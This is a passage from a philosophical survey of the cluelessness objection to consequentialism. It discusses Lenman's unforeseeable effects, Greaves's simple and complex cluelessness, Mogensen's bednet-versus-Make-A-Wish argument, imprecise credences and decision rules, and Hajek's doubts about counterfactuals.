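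The trouble is worse with quantities that vary continuously. Suppose a factory makes cubes with sides up to 2 centimeters long. If all lengths are equally likely, the chance that the next cube has a side under 1 centimeter is one half. A cube has a side under 1 centimeter exactly when its volume is under 1 cubic centimeter, so if all volumes up to 8 cubic centimeters are equally likely, the chance is one eighth. Neither length nor volume is obviously the right quantity to treat as equally likely to take any value.

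Chappell first answers that the expected-value reply doesn't need the principle. Somebody who asks "What if the child you save is an ancestor of a future Hitler?" has given no reason to think a future Hitler is more likely if the child lives than if the child dies. Until they do, the value of saving the child stays at one life. This places the burden of proof sensibly, but it doesn't fully answer Lenman's objection. Calculating expected value requires some figure for the expectation of U, and an agent who leaves U out of the sum has treated that figure as zero. Greaves concedes that her reply presupposes some form of the principle. Otherwise, she says, nobody could criticize a person who had a credence of 0.9 that helping old ladies leads to dictators and admitted having no reason for it.

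Greaves defends a restricted form instead. The book and the cubes show only that the principle fails if people apply it to every way of dividing up the possibilities. Someone who knows only that a coin has two sides should surely have a credence of a half in heads. Medical statistics relies on the same kind of reasoning. To work out from a trial how likely a drug is to help, researchers have to start with some credences about the drug, and they usually choose "flat" ones that favor no result. A patient who rejected all indifference reasoning would have no grounds for following a doctor's advice about what the test results mean. Greaves admits that nobody yet knows how to state the correct restriction, but she thinks we can recognize some cases where the principle applies without it, including the old lady's.

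Her case seems better than the book's. "Not red" covers several colors and "red" only one, so the answer depends on how finely one divides them. Mirror-image stories always divide into the same number of pieces, because any detail added to the story in which helping leads to the dictator can also be added to its counterpart. This explains why the usual counterexamples do not carry over, though it isn't a general theory of when indifference is reasonable.

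Friederich objects that real cases are rarely so symmetrical. Helping the old lady makes it more likely that, five years later, the helper will have befriended her, met her children or fallen in love with her son. He proposes a looser test for simple cluelessness, which requires only that the agent have no reason to think the unforeseeable effects of either act would tend to be substantially better. Greaves could reply that she already counts an effect as foreseeable if the agent has reason to think it more likely given one act than the other, so the friendship belongs in F. The more distant effects, such as what any grandchildren of the helper and the son would do, are still as hard to foresee as before.

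A bias far too small for anyone to detect could reverse the verdict. Suppose each of the 10,000 later effects in the random walk had a 0.5001 probability of being bad and a 0.4999 probability of being good. The expectation of S would then be −2, and the expected advantage of helping would be 1 − 2 = −1. An agent with no evidence of bias in either direction can still reasonably treat the expectation as zero. But once there are specific reasons on both sides, the possibilities are no longer symmetric, and the reply doesn't apply.

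Mason (2004), in *Consequentialism and the Principle of Indifference*, accepts that we cannot predict long-run consequences and that no independent argument supports the principle, but she denies that this counts against consequentialism. P. F. Strawson said that we cannot justify induction, the practice of expecting the future to resemble the past, by anything more basic, because reasoning this way is part of what being rational means. Mason thinks the same is true of treating unforeseeable effects as neutral, and that anyone who stops doing so gives up practical rationality as a whole.

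Mason's argument works well against someone who rejects the principle of indifference only when consequentialists use it. A person choosing between two trains to further their own career also has no idea which journey will lead to a chance meeting that changes their life, and sensibly takes the faster one. But Mason's comparison doesn't show which version of the principle is part of rationality, and the unrestricted version leads to contradictions. Her argument is most convincing in the cases where Greaves's restricted principle applies anyway.

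### What a drop in the ocean weighs

Lenman has three more objections to the expected-value reply, and they don't depend on whether indifference is a good principle. In the first, he imagines planners choosing between two French beaches for the D-Day landings. One beach is probably much better for defeating Hitler, but the planners have no military reason to prefer either. They do know that if they land at the first beach, a dog will break its leg. Lenman thinks this gives them at best an extremely weak reason to choose the second beach, because the dog's leg matters so little compared with what they don't know. He thinks the same is true of all the foreseeable effects of our acts.

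Chappell answers that the strength of a reason depends on the size of the effect itself, not on how it compares with everything else at stake. If saving a life is very important, it stays very important when larger things are also at stake. The MIT notes make the same point. This seems correct for the expected-value standard, which uses the difference in expected value between the two acts, regardless of what share of the total it represents. If the planners' other reasons for choosing each beach are exactly balanced, they should spare the dog.

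Many people will still feel that the dog should not decide the invasion. Cowen plausibly explains this by noting that some comparisons are rough, so a small improvement to one option doesn't make it the better one. If we cannot rank either Beethoven or Mozart above the other, discovering one more short piano piece by Beethoven won't settle the matter. Real planners would know many things about tides, defenses and roads, and their judgment that the beaches were equally good would be rough in this way. Lenman's planners are in a much less common situation, because they know nothing that bears on the choice. People may therefore object to letting the dog decide because they are imagining ordinary planners.

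Lenman also calls it "a sophistry" to treat two kinds of zero expected value alike. In one, we know the act will have no important effects. In the other, we know its effects will be massive but have no idea whether they will be good or bad. Chappell agrees that these situations are very different, but thinks the difference should show up in how the agent feels and how much it wants more information. In the random walk example, an agent that learned the value of S before choosing could help when 1 + S was positive and walk past when it was negative. On average, this would yield about 39 more than always helping. If the agent knew that there were no later effects, it would gain nothing from the information. So the expected-value standard distinguishes the two zeros by how much the agent would gain from finding out more, and treats them alike only when there is nothing more to find out.

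The last of these objections is that some trivial acts may have no massive ramifications. If a large U weakens the reasons that F provides, it weakens them less for such acts, so a consequentialist could have stronger reasons to do trivial things than to save lives, which would be absurd. This follows only if a large U weakens reasons, which Chappell denies.

### One choice and many

A more general doubt remains about why anyone should trust expected value. In the random-walk case, an agent that always helps does the objectively better thing 50.4% of the time, compared with 50% for an agent that tosses a coin. According to the MIT notes, Lenman argues that only the actual results of deciding by expected value could justify doing so, which brings back the worry about choosing a decision procedure.

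Chappell replies that expected value was never meant to make the best outcome likely, as the choice between the two rescue plans showed. The argument for the expected-value standard is that no other rule the agent could follow with the same information would do better on average over enough decisions like this one. The MIT notes add that there may be independent grounds for preferring it as a criterion of rightness, since it may fit the subject of morality better than actual results do.

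Joanna Burch-Brown argued in 2014 that statistical theory makes Lenman's objection too pessimistic. She holds that we have good reason to believe that certain patterns of action tend to have better consequences, and so to recommend strategies that follow them. The random walk can illustrate how this might work. Suppose people make 10,000 choices like the one about the old lady, each with its own 10,000 later effects. The foreseeable gains add up to 10,000. The later effects partly offset each other, so the standard deviation of their total is also 10,000. Always helping then has about an 84% chance of turning out better than never helping. With 40,000 choices, the chance rises to about 98%.

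Burch-Brown therefore denies that ignorance about single acts means ignorance about which ways of acting are best. This is statistically right if there are enough choices and the later effects do not lean toward good or bad. The number of choices needed grows with the square of the typical size of the later effects. If they typically came to a million times the foreseeable gain instead of a hundred, it would take a trillion choices to reach the same 84%. With the bias of 0.5001 toward bad effects, repetition would make it increasingly certain that helping did harm. So the agent still needs either indifference or some evidence that no such bias exists.

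### Large stakes and slight knowledge

Cowen accepts that the distant future is radically uncertain but argues that foreseeable effects still matter. He imagines a suicide bomber about to set off a nuclear device in midtown Manhattan. Stopping the bomber will change who is born for the rest of history and may bring about another Hitler. Yet nobody who heard that the bomb had gone off would be relieved. In a variation on the D-Day case, landing at one beach will kill a hundred civilians and landing at the other will kill none. Cowen thinks the planners should obviously choose the second beach. He concludes that uncertainty about the long run should lead us to give less weight to small benefits and more to big ones, a position he calls "big event consequentialism".

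On the objective standard, large stakes help less than this suggests. If the foreseeable gain in the random walk is 100 instead of 1, the act has about an 84% chance of turning out better. But with a million later effects the chance falls to about 54%, and with enough of them even saving Manhattan would leave it close to 50%. On the expected-value standard, large stakes are unnecessary, because under simple cluelessness a foreseeable gain of 1 is enough to make the act better. Cowen's special treatment of big events makes sense mainly for agents whose comparisons are rough.

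Cowen has a better argument about what the agent knows. Suppose the planners have no idea which beach is better in calm weather, but learn that the first would be better in a windstorm. They should choose the first beach, even though storms are very rare at that time of year. Cowen rejects Lenman's premise that we know nothing about the consequences that matter most, because he thinks we almost always have some slight idea about them. The bomb, for instance, would probably encourage more attacks and make a general collapse more likely, so its foreseeable effects go beyond the deaths on the day.

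Cowen's windstorm case shows that an agent doesn't need to know much to have a reason for choosing one beach over another. But the agent's slight idea is about who wins the war, while Lenman's remote effects include everything that follows from the victory, and it is harder to have even a slight idea about those. The windstorm also favors only one beach, and Cowen doesn't consider planners who have a slight reason to choose each.

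Cowen also argues that if everything else is incalculable, even a small chance that the world will end soon should decide what we do. An asteroid might destroy the earth next year, and in that case stopping the bomber is clearly better. This argument assumes that the incalculable cases give no reason to favor either choice. An agent who accepts that assumption has already accepted the conclusion of Greaves's argument from mirror images and doesn't need Cowen's argument.

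### Whether the remote effects belong to the act

Someone could also block the argument by counting fewer things as consequences. According to the MIT notes, we often talk as if a causal chain is broken when another person makes a voluntary choice or a coincidence intervenes. We would not normally say that a shopkeeper who sells steak knives causes the stabbing that a customer later commits. On this view, the Holocaust would not be a consequence of saving Hitler's ancestor. Friederich reaches a similar result by asking how easily a causal link would break. Flipping a switch lights a lamp under almost any conditions, but helping an old lady leads to the birth of a particular child only if countless other details are exactly right, so he thinks it rather arbitrary to single out her helper as the cause.

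Such distinctions help in deciding whom to blame, but they are of little use to a maximizing agent, which compares total outcomes. If the child exists in one outcome and not in the other, the outcomes differ whether or not anyone calls the act the cause. The MIT notes also express doubt that the narrower view is faithful to consequentialism, because the reasons for giving to famine relief seem no weaker when a corrupt government caused the famine than when a drought did.

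### Whether a true theory has to guide anyone

Dorsey's comparison with scepticism about the external world concerns the last step in the argument, from people's ignorance to the falsity of consequentialism. The comparison is a good defense of the theory's truth, since facts don't generally depend on our being able to find them, but it is less convincing as a defense of the theory's usefulness. People who can't refute the sceptic can still cross a room by trusting their eyes, but they have nothing comparable to trust if they judge acts only by actual total consequences.

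Chappell makes the point more generally. He thinks we have to settle what matters before asking whether we can keep track of it, and that it is wishful thinking to change our view of what matters so that we come out knowing what to do. Suppose the gods give someone a box and say only that opening it will either cause a future holocaust or prevent one. The person has no reason either to open it or to leave it shut. It would still be strange to conclude that the holocaust doesn't matter, since anyone decent would badly want to know what the box will do.

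Lenman thinks people should ordinarily not treat invisible consequences as a moral concern. He grants that they may matter enormously, but only in the way that earthquakes and meteor impacts do. He also says that we can't sensibly bring up Hitler's crimes when judging the person who saved his ancestor. Chappell accepts this last point but says it doesn't count against consequentialism, because judging a person's character is different from saying which outcomes to care about. He seems to be right, and the demand that every true moral theory give guidance looks hard to defend against the case of the box.

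The argument about Hitler's guilt is harder to dismiss, because it starts from something people know and doesn't assume that a moral theory must guide action. A consequentialist who uses expected value can answer it easily. The foreseeable effects of the Holocaust were monstrous, and there was no reason to expect the remote future to compensate for them, so it was wrong. A consequentialist who judges acts by their actual results can't give this answer. One option, which Slater discusses, is to accept widespread ignorance about which acts are right and maintain that the theory is true anyway.

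That option has a drawback that neither Dorsey's comparison nor Chappell's box reveals. In *Debunking Objective Consequentialism*, Silva observes that people look for the correct moral theory by starting from what they think they know about particular acts. If judging acts by their actual results means that people know almost nothing about which acts are right, they lose much of their evidence for any moral theory, including objective consequentialism. Slater's other suggestion could restore a little of this evidence. He describes closed scenarios, where the description of the case rules out massive ramification, for example by saying that everything will end an hour after the act. Consequentialists can work out which act is right in such a case and compare the answer with their own judgment. But real choices are not made in closed scenarios, and Slater doubts that many people will be satisfied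 with either response.

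## Greaves: when reasons about the far future conflict

An agent can reasonably treat unforeseeable effects as neutral when it has no specific reason to connect them with either act. Greaves thinks that in many important decisions the agent does have such reasons, and they conflict. She calls this complex cluelessness. It arises in a choice between two acts when three conditions hold:

1. The agent has some reasons to think that the unforeseeable consequences of the first act would systematically tend to be substantially better than those of the second.
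2. The agent also has some reasons to think the opposite.
3. It is unclear how to weigh these reasons against each other.

These effects still belong in U, the unforeseeable part of the difference between the acts, but mirror-image stories no longer show that the expected value of U is zero.

### What a bednet calculation leaves out

Greaves takes her main example from effective altruism, a movement whose members try to do as much good as they can with the money and time they give. Many of them rely on evaluators who rank charities by the good each does per dollar. When Greaves wrote, the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes insecticide-treated bednets, consistently ranked first. The standard calculation included only the malaria deaths that the nets prevent among children under five. In slides for a talk on the paper, Greaves puts the cost of saving one child at $3,000, or about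 $50 for each year of healthy life.

A child who survives may gain 60 years of life, but the survival also affects other people. It adds one person to the population at first. The child may later have children, which would add more, but parents who expect fewer of their children to die may choose to have fewer. Any resulting population growth could be good or bad. Greaves thinks nobody can rule out, or be confident, that overpopulation makes these further effects harmful and more important than the benefit to the child. She also cites Emily Clough's worry that when outsiders pay for health services, governments provide less and citizens stop demanding more.

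The evidence conflicts even on whether saving children makes the population larger. *Maximal cluelessness* (Mogensen 2019) cites several studies in which falling birth rates offset the lives saved, and others in which births fall by less than one for each death averted. There are also reasons on both sides about whether a larger population would be better. More people put more strain on the natural world, but larger populations have historically produced more inventions, and some philosophers argue that an additional life worth living is good in itself. A donor would have to weigh these environmental, economic and ethical considerations against each other, and there is no accepted way to do this.

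### Why indifference gives no help

For every story in which helping the old lady led to a dictator, there was an exact counterpart in which walking past her did. The arguments about population don't have this symmetry. Swapping "donate" and "don't donate" in the argument that crowding destroys habitats doesn't produce the argument that larger populations produce more inventors.

According to Greaves, the donor's evidence is symmetrical only in the very coarse sense that there are reasons on both sides and the donor has no way to weigh them. She says no remotely plausible principle requires equal credence in a claim and its denial whenever the arguments about it are inconclusive. Suppose one doctor thinks a lump is harmless because of its shape, and another thinks it is dangerous because of the patient's family history. A patient who can't judge between them has no particular reason to settle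 on a credence of exactly one half.

### Credences without a single value

If a credence of one half is unjustified, other precise credences seem to be too. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, illustrates this with a stranger who pulls a tube of toothpaste, then a live jellyfish, then a travel-sized tube of toothpaste from a bag. It is hard to defend any exact credence that the next object will be toothpaste. Elga notes that more computing power would not obviously help, because the evidence itself seems too unspecific.

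Many philosophers respond that the agent should have imprecise credences, which means representing its beliefs by a set of probability functions instead of a single one. For the toothpaste, the set might contain every probability from 10% to 80%. On this view, the evidence doesn't determine a correct figure, so the agent isn't just unsure which one is correct. Greaves explores this idea as a way to describe the donor's situation but doesn't commit to it.

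An agent with imprecise credences can't simply maximize expected value, because an act may have a different expected value on each function in the set. Greaves considers three rules for deciding which acts are permissible:

- On the liberal rule, an act is permissible if no alternative has a higher expected value on every function in the set.
- On the restrictive rule, an act is permissible only if no alternative has a higher expected value on any function in the set.
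- On the supervaluational rule, an act is determinately permissible if it has the highest expected value, or ties for it, on every function. It is determinately impermissible if it does so on none. Otherwise it is indeterminate whether the act is permissible.

The accepted manuscript of Greaves's paper words the supervaluational rule differently, saying that an act is determinately permissible if no alternative does better on "all" the functions. That is the liberal test, and it would make both options determinately permissible in the cases where she calls their status indeterminate. Her argument works only if "all" is replaced with "any". Her slides give the rule in the form stated here. Rinard (2015) also gives it in *A Decision Theory for Imprecise Probabilities*, deriving it from a general theory of vagueness.

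### One donation under three rules

Suppose a donation brings a direct benefit of 10 and will later have an effect worth either +50 or −50, while keeping the money is worth 0. If p is the credence that the later effect is good, the expected value of donating is

10 + 50p − 50(1 − p) = 100p − 40.

If p could be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7, the expected value runs from −10 to +30. Donating is better than keeping the money if p is above 0.4 and worse if p is below it, and the evidence doesn't favor either range.

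Under the liberal rule, the donor may either donate or keep the money. Under the restrictive rule, both options are impermissible, because each does worse than the other on some function. Under the supervaluational rule, it is indeterminate whether donating is permissible, and also whether keeping the money is.

Greaves asks which rule explains the discomfort people feel in such cases. Some would-be donors give nothing, and others give less than they otherwise would, in case their sacrifice is wasted or does harm. The liberal rule lets donors choose arbitrarily, as Buridan's ass could have done instead of starving between two equally good options. But sensible people aren't troubled by an exact tie, so this doesn't explain the discomfort. The restrictive rule makes both options wrong. This is an unusual moral dilemma, since neither option need involve anything abhorrent, such as killing.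 If we can say only that both are wrong, donors may as well pick arbitrarily again. Greaves finds the supervaluational rule the most promising because, under it, donors want to do what is permissible and have to do something definite, but there is no definite fact about what is permissible.

The example also differs from an exact tie in a way that doesn't depend on how anybody feels. One extra wisp of hay would break the tie for the ass, but raising the direct benefit of the donation from 10 to 15 changes none of the three rules' verdicts, because the expected value, which then runs from −5 to +35, still includes both losses and gains. They agree that the donor should give only when the direct benefit exceeds 20, or when new evidence raises the lowest credence above 0.4. So even under the liberal rule, calling both options permissible doesn't mean they are equally good.

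### How many choices are like this

Greaves then raises a doubt about her own diagnosis. The three conditions also hold when a government decides whether to go to war, or a person decides which job to take, whether to have children or whether to give up caffeine. Each choice has good reasons on both sides and no standard way to weigh them. Most people learn to live with some arbitrariness in these decisions, and Greaves thinks constant paralysis over them would border on mental illness. She concludes that either donors who feel paralyzed are also overreacting, or the three conditions don't explain what is troubling them.

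This is a good reason to doubt her explanation of the feeling, but a weaker reason to doubt that the expected-value standard fails to give an answer. Someone choosing a job usually has preferences to fall back on and may never ask which job would be best for the world over all time. Donors whose whole purpose is to do the most good have no other basis for choosing, and neither does a maximizing agent, whether or not it feels any discomfort.

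Yim (2019) argues in *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* that the distinction between simple and complex cases fails and that cluelessness is a worse problem than Greaves believes. Greaves's example of a simple case looks vulnerable to this argument. Helping an old lady across the road may encourage onlookers to be kind, but it may also hold up traffic and make drivers resent pedestrians. Both effects could spread, and the helper has some slight reason to expect each. If the three conditions hold even here, the expected-value reply to Lenman may apply to hardly any real acts.

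Greaves could defend the distinction by applying it to effects instead of acts. Which children strangers conceive that night is still a matter of mirror-image stories, so those effects cancel in expectation. The influence on onlookers and drivers does not cancel, but her conditions require reasons to expect *substantially* better consequences, and these reasons may be too slight. However, the benefit to the old lady is also slight, which weakens this defense. The distinction probably survives, but acts with only the simple kind of effect may be rare. Greaves's answer to Lenman would then address the effects he emphasized, which come from changing who is born, but would not show that agents can usually tell which act has the higher expected value.

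### Mogensen: bednets or a day as Batkid

Andreas Mogensen's 2021 paper in the *Philosophical Quarterly* takes Greaves's argument furthest. Mogensen compares the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bednets, with the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which arranges special experiences for critically ill children. A wish costs about $7,500 on average. The charity evaluator GiveWell estimated in 2018 that the Against Malaria Foundation could do as much good as preventing a young child's death for between $757 and $3,197. Effective altruists usually think the choice between the two charities is easy.

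Mogensen argues that someone who cares only about the impartial good need not prefer the bednets. The argument has three steps. First, differences in expected value between acts depend almost entirely on the long run. Second, our evidence about the long run is so poor that a rational agent should have imprecise credences, represented by a set of probability functions spread out enough that Make-A-Wish has the higher expected value on at least one of them. Third, an agent with imprecise credences should prefer one act to another only if it has a higher expected value on every function in the set. Mogensen calls this the maximality rule. It permits the same acts as the liberal rule in Greaves's paper.

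Mogensen cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's estimate that reducing the risk of human extinction by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred million lives. By that estimate, a donation that saved one child would do no good on balance if it also raised the risk by one in ten million billion. Bednets affect population, economic growth and the environment, all of which presumably change that risk, and nobody can say in which direction.

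Mogensen admits that he can't prove that credences should be so spread out. Philosophers have no worked-out theory of which functions belong in the set, so he relies on an intuition that he thinks most people share. But large stakes strengthen his position, because even a tiny spread in credences is then enough. In the donation example, suppose the later effect is worth plus or minus 50 million instead of 50. For the expected value to run from −10 to +30, the credence needs to range only from 0.4999998 to 0.5000002. To show that the bednets are better, someone would have to defend a credence about the remote future that is precise to within a few ten-millionths.

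Adding more charities can change the result. Suppose p is the credence that a larger population will turn out well, and a family-planning charity has an expected value of 50 − 100p, which runs from +20 when p is 0.3 to −20 when p is 0.7. The bednets are worth 100p − 40 as before, and Make-A-Wish is worth 0. At least one of the other two charities has a positive expected value at every p, so Make-A-Wish never has the highest. But neither charity beats it at every credence, so the maximality rule permits giving to it. A stricter rule, which Mogensen calls liberal and Greaves uses in her slides, permits an act only if it has the highest expected value on some credence function, so it would exclude Make-A-Wish. The two rules always agree when there are only two options.

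Mogensen doubts that this rescues the usual rankings, because family planning may have unintended effects of its own. He expects projects meant to protect the distant future directly to do no better, since there is little evidence that they achieve their aims. Even so, he is inclined to believe the effective altruists' conclusions, but he can't find a convincing decision theory that supports them while giving due weight to both the long run and how little we know about it.

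### Settling on one number

Greaves thinks a much simpler response may be correct. Orthodox Bayesians hold that a rational agent has a single, precise credence for every possibility it considers. On this view, the donor should somehow settle on a value of p and calculate the expected value. Donating has an expected value of 25 with a credence of 0.65, and −5 with a credence of 0.35. Two donors with the same evidence might reach opposite conclusions, but each would know what to do.

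Anthony DiGiovanni (2026), in a post also titled *Cluelessness*, collects several arguments for this response and replies to them. One is that people have to choose something, so they may as well turn their uncertainty into numbers. DiGiovanni answers that having to choose between two options doesn't give them a reason to favor either, which seems right. A prisoner who has to pick one of two unmarked doors will pick one, but the choice doesn't show that the prisoner had any reason to think that door was better.

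Another argument is that people make better decisions and predictions when they use precise figures. DiGiovanni objects that any standard for "better decisions" already assumes a precise probability distribution. This objection doesn't hold for predictions, because anybody can compare a forecaster's figures with what later happened. But nobody can do that for the total consequences of a donation, so success with shorter-term forecasts supports using precise figures for those consequences only if the skill carries over to them.

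On the other side, Hájek and Smithson, in *Rationality and indeterminate probabilities*, argue that rationality may even require imprecise credences. One of their arguments assumes that a person's beliefs and desires are whatever best makes sense of how they are disposed to behave. Several probability functions may do this equally well, in which case there is no fact about which one the person has.

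Mogensen mentions a pattern of choices, due to Daniel Ellsberg, that no single probability function can explain. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others, each black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, which makes sense if they think black has a probability below one third. They would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow", which makes sense only if red has a lower probability than black, and so black has a probability above one third. The maximality rule permits this pair of choices. Whether that counts in the rule's favor depends on whether the choices are reasonable.

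### Elga's two bets

Elga argues that imprecise credences are a mistake, because there is no acceptable rule for acting on them. He imagines an agent who cares only about money and will be offered two bets on a claim H, one immediately after the other. Bet A pays $15 if H is false and loses $10 if H is true. Bet B pays $15 if H is true and loses $10 if it is false. The agent knows about both bets in advance and won't change its mind about H in between. Taking both guarantees a gain of $5, so Elga thinks it would be irrational to refuse both.

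If p is the agent's credence in H, the expected values are

Bet A: 15 − 25p
Bet B: 25p − 10.

Bet A is worth taking when p is below 0.6, and Bet B when p is above 0.4. Every value of p meets at least one of these conditions, so an agent with a precise credence always takes at least one bet. But if the agent's credence runs from 0.3 to 0.7, the liberal rule permits it to refuse Bet A, because p might be above 0.6, and then to refuse Bet B, because p might be below 0.4. An agent that refuses both bets gets nothing, when taking both would have guaranteed it $5.

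A rule could avoid this by making the agent act on the midpoint of its range. Elga replies that using the midpoint defeats the purpose of having a range. Suppose a ticket pays $100 if a claim is true, and the agent's credence in that claim runs from 10% to 80%. The agent would have to value the ticket at exactly $45. If the evidence is too vague to justify a credence of exactly 45%, it seems too vague to justify that exact price.

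Elga (2012), in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, concedes that the argument does not work against another rule, which tells the agent to choose the act whose lowest expected value is highest. An agent that follows this rule and looks ahead will see that it will take Bet B if it takes Bet A, and refuse Bet B if it refuses Bet A. Taking both guarantees a gain of $5, so it takes both. But the rule sometimes requires an agent to pay to avoid relevant information. In the donation example, the rule would favor keeping the money, because the lowest expected value of donating is −10. Mogensen considers requiring this kind of caution absurdly pessimistic.

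Rinard thinks the supervaluational rule handles Elga's case. Refusing both bets is wrong on every function in the set, so it is determinately impermissible. It can still be indeterminate whether the agent may refuse either bet taken alone. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argue that Elga's assumptions about rational sequences of choices are too strong, and that an agent with imprecise credences can choose reasonably without them. Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, also thinks Elga's argument does not succeed.

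The agent can also apply the liberal rule to whole plans. Taking both bets is better than refusing both on every function, so no permissible plan includes two refusals. If the agent has already refused Bet A, it must therefore take Bet B, although it could have refused Bet B if nobody had offered Bet A. This violates the principle of decision-tree separability, on which a rational choice depends only on what still lies ahead. DiGiovanni is willing to give up this principle, which related arguments against imprecise credences also assume.

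Elga's bets are relevant to the charities. If the values of the bednets and the family-planning charity add up, supporting both is worth 10 whatever p is, because their risks offset each other. A donor who considers them one at a time and refuses each misses a gain that exists under every function in the set. So an agent with imprecise credences has good reason to look for combinations of acts whose risks offset each other before concluding that it is clueless, though such a combination won't always exist. Elga may have shown that a donor needs a precise credence, but the choice of credence would still be arbitrary, since he allows that the same evidence may permit more than one.

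### Effects nobody has thought of

The donation example assumes that the donor can at least describe the two possible later effects. DiGiovanni argues that real agents often can't. Some possible consequences have never occurred to them, and they can describe others only in broad terms, such as "civilization spreads into space", that cover both very good and very bad outcomes. DiGiovanni calls this condition unawareness and builds an argument on three premises:

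1. An impartial reason to prefer one act must be a reason to expect that an idealized version of ourselves, able to add up all the possible consequences, would find that its expected value was higher.
2. If our understanding of the consequences is coarse enough, we have no grounds for expecting this of either act, or for expecting a tie.
3. Our understanding of total consequences is that coarse for any pair of acts.

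DiGiovanni concludes that nobody has an impartial justification for preferring any act to any other. He thinks, for example, that work to reduce the risk AI poses to humanity has positive value on some reasonable estimates and negative value on others. His conclusion applies only to reasons that come from adding up everybody's good. People can still have other reasons to be honest or compassionate, but a maximizing agent that considers only the total value of outcomes has none.

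A natural reply is that effects nobody has thought of are as likely to be good as bad, so they cancel in expectation. DiGiovanni objects that discovering a new consideration should change our view of those still undiscovered, which breaks the symmetry. This objection isn't convincing as it stands, because assuming symmetry may have been reasonable before the discovery, just as a credence of one half in heads may be reasonable before we learn that a coin is bent.

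Robi Rahman argued similarly in the comments that if people have information about which way their estimates are biased, they should correct the estimates and act on them. DiGiovanni replied that the information we already have points in several directions, and that the overall correction is unclear. This is a better argument because it no longer relies on future discoveries. But it has the same structure as Greaves's argument about bednets, so it won't persuade anyone who thinks conflicting evidence calls for a single best guess. Vasco Grilo, another commenter, rejects DiGiovanni's conclusion for this reason, citing Elga.

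One objection to the argument, which DiGiovanni attributes to Ngo, is that people never have complete models of the consequences even in simple practical decisions, yet presumably aren't clueless about those. DiGiovanni answers that our understanding is too coarse only when the comparison depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in the details. A cook who has never thought of most of what could go wrong with a dinner still knows how ovens work and has made many dinners before. Nobody has comparable knowledge or experience of improving the whole future, and effective altruists have repeatedly discovered considerations that reversed their view of whether a project was good.

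This is a principled way to distinguish the two kinds of case, but it makes the third premise a matter of degree. Decisions about a vaccine or a dam, for example, fall between cooking dinner and steering the whole of history, because people understand some of the mechanisms and have some record of success. DiGiovanni can grant that such knowledge justifies comparing the effects over a few decades. To justify comparing total consequences, the agent would also need to know something about the effects after that.

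## What each argument finds indeterminate, and whether other ethical theories escape

Finnis argues that a maximizing agent lacks a common scale of value and a closed list of options, Lenman that the agent lacks knowledge of what will follow, and Greaves that the agent lacks determinate probabilities. Hajek also worries that there may be no fact about what an unperformed act would have led to.

### Acts that nobody performs

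Suppose someone helps an old lady across the road instead of going to the pub. Going to the pub has no consequences, because it never happened. Taken literally, the claim that the right act is the one with the best consequences is therefore trivial, because only the act performed has any consequences, so they are both the best and the worst. Consequentialists obviously mean to include the consequences that the other act would have had, and Hajek argues that in the long run there is no truth about those.

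If the world contains chance events, the first coin that anyone would have tossed after the visit to the pub might have landed heads and might have landed tails. Hajek therefore thinks it is false that it would have landed heads and false that it would have landed tails. Followers of the philosopher Robert Stalnaker say that both claims are indeterminate, but they agree that neither is true. Every later conception depends on chance in the same way, and each child's life affects which children are conceived afterward.

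A similar problem arises in a world without chance, because "going to the pub" covers many slightly different acts. Arriving 17 milliseconds after a given second might lead to a line of saints, and arriving a millisecond later to a line of tyrants. Greaves avoids this by assuming the acts are described precisely enough. Hajek replies that nobody can choose to arrive at one millisecond rather than the next. Even if God told people what would follow from each precise arrival, they couldn't use the information. He calls this clumsiness and thinks it is worse than cluelessness.

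Hajek also doubts that specifying an act precisely is enough to settle what would follow from it. In a deterministic world, the future follows from the state of the whole world, of which one person's movements are a tiny part. A defender of Greaves could say that we should change only the act and keep everything else as it actually was. People often reason this way when they turn down a bet on heads, see the coin land heads, and say "I would have won". Hajek answers that a different act would have required either a small breach of the laws of nature or a different past, right back to the Big Bang, and that there may be many equally small ways to make either change. A philosopher could stipulate one of these ways. But if an equally reasonable choice would reverse the verdict on the two acts, it is hard to believe that the verdict was a fact before the stipulation.

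Hajek's remedy is to use probabilities. Suppose a psychopath connects a doomsday device to a fair coin, so that billions of people will die if it lands heads. Before the toss, it is not true that billions would die, so a theory based only on what would happen can't fully explain why the act is so wrong, whereas a theory that averages over the chances can. Averaging also applies to unperformed acts, because the chance of heads given that someone goes to the pub is one half whether or not anybody goes. Hajek's argument therefore counts against the objective standard but not the expected-value standard.

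### A perfect forecaster and a common scale

Two hypothetical cases show how the arguments differ. In the first, the agent has a perfect forecaster, who knows every fact but has no special insight into value. In the second, the agent has no forecaster, but all goods share a common scale.

| Source of the difficulty | What is missing | Would a perfect forecaster remove it? | Would a common scale remove it? | Does expected value help? |
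|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incommensurable goods (Finnis) | A way to total different goods | No | Yes | No, because it needs the scale |
| Endless alternatives (Finnis) | A settled list of options | Partly | No | Partly, by showing when to stop looking |
| Unforeseeable effects (Lenman) | Knowledge of what will follow | Yes | No | Yes, if the possibilities are symmetrical |
| Conflicting reasons (Greaves) | Determinate probabilities | Yes, by supplying new evidence | Only where the conflict is about value | No, because it needs the probabilities |
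| Unperformed acts (Hajek) | Facts about what would have followed | No | No | Yes, because it uses probabilities instead |

The forecaster only partly solves the problem of endless alternatives because it can't determine which of them count as options. People's imprecise control over their actions makes this harder. For example, a person might happen to arrive at an exact millisecond but can't decide to do so.

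In Greaves's cases, the forecaster could tell a donor exactly how the bednets would affect the population. But if the donor's credences were imprecise, the forecaster could not say which choice had the higher expected value on the evidence available before the forecast, because there was no such fact. Hajek therefore thinks "cluelessness" is the wrong word for Greaves's problem and calls it "orthogonal" to Lenman's. People may know their own credences well and see clearly that those credences do not rank the options. A common scale would settle part of the donor's conflict, such as how to weigh extra lives against damage to the natural world, but not how many extra lives there would be.

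### Which arguments support one another

Finnis's argument about goods makes Lenman's much harder to answer. Koons explains in *Incommensurability, Incomparability and Prudence* that the expected-value reply needs more than a ranking of outcomes. Suppose outcome A is better than B, B is better than C, and someone has to choose between B for certain and an even chance of A or C. If A is worth 10 and C is worth 0, the gamble is worth 5, which is better than B if B is worth 4 but worse if B is worth 6. The ranking is the same in both cases, so it can't settle the choice alone. Nearly every choice involves some risk, so without such numbers expected value would rarely determine which option is best.

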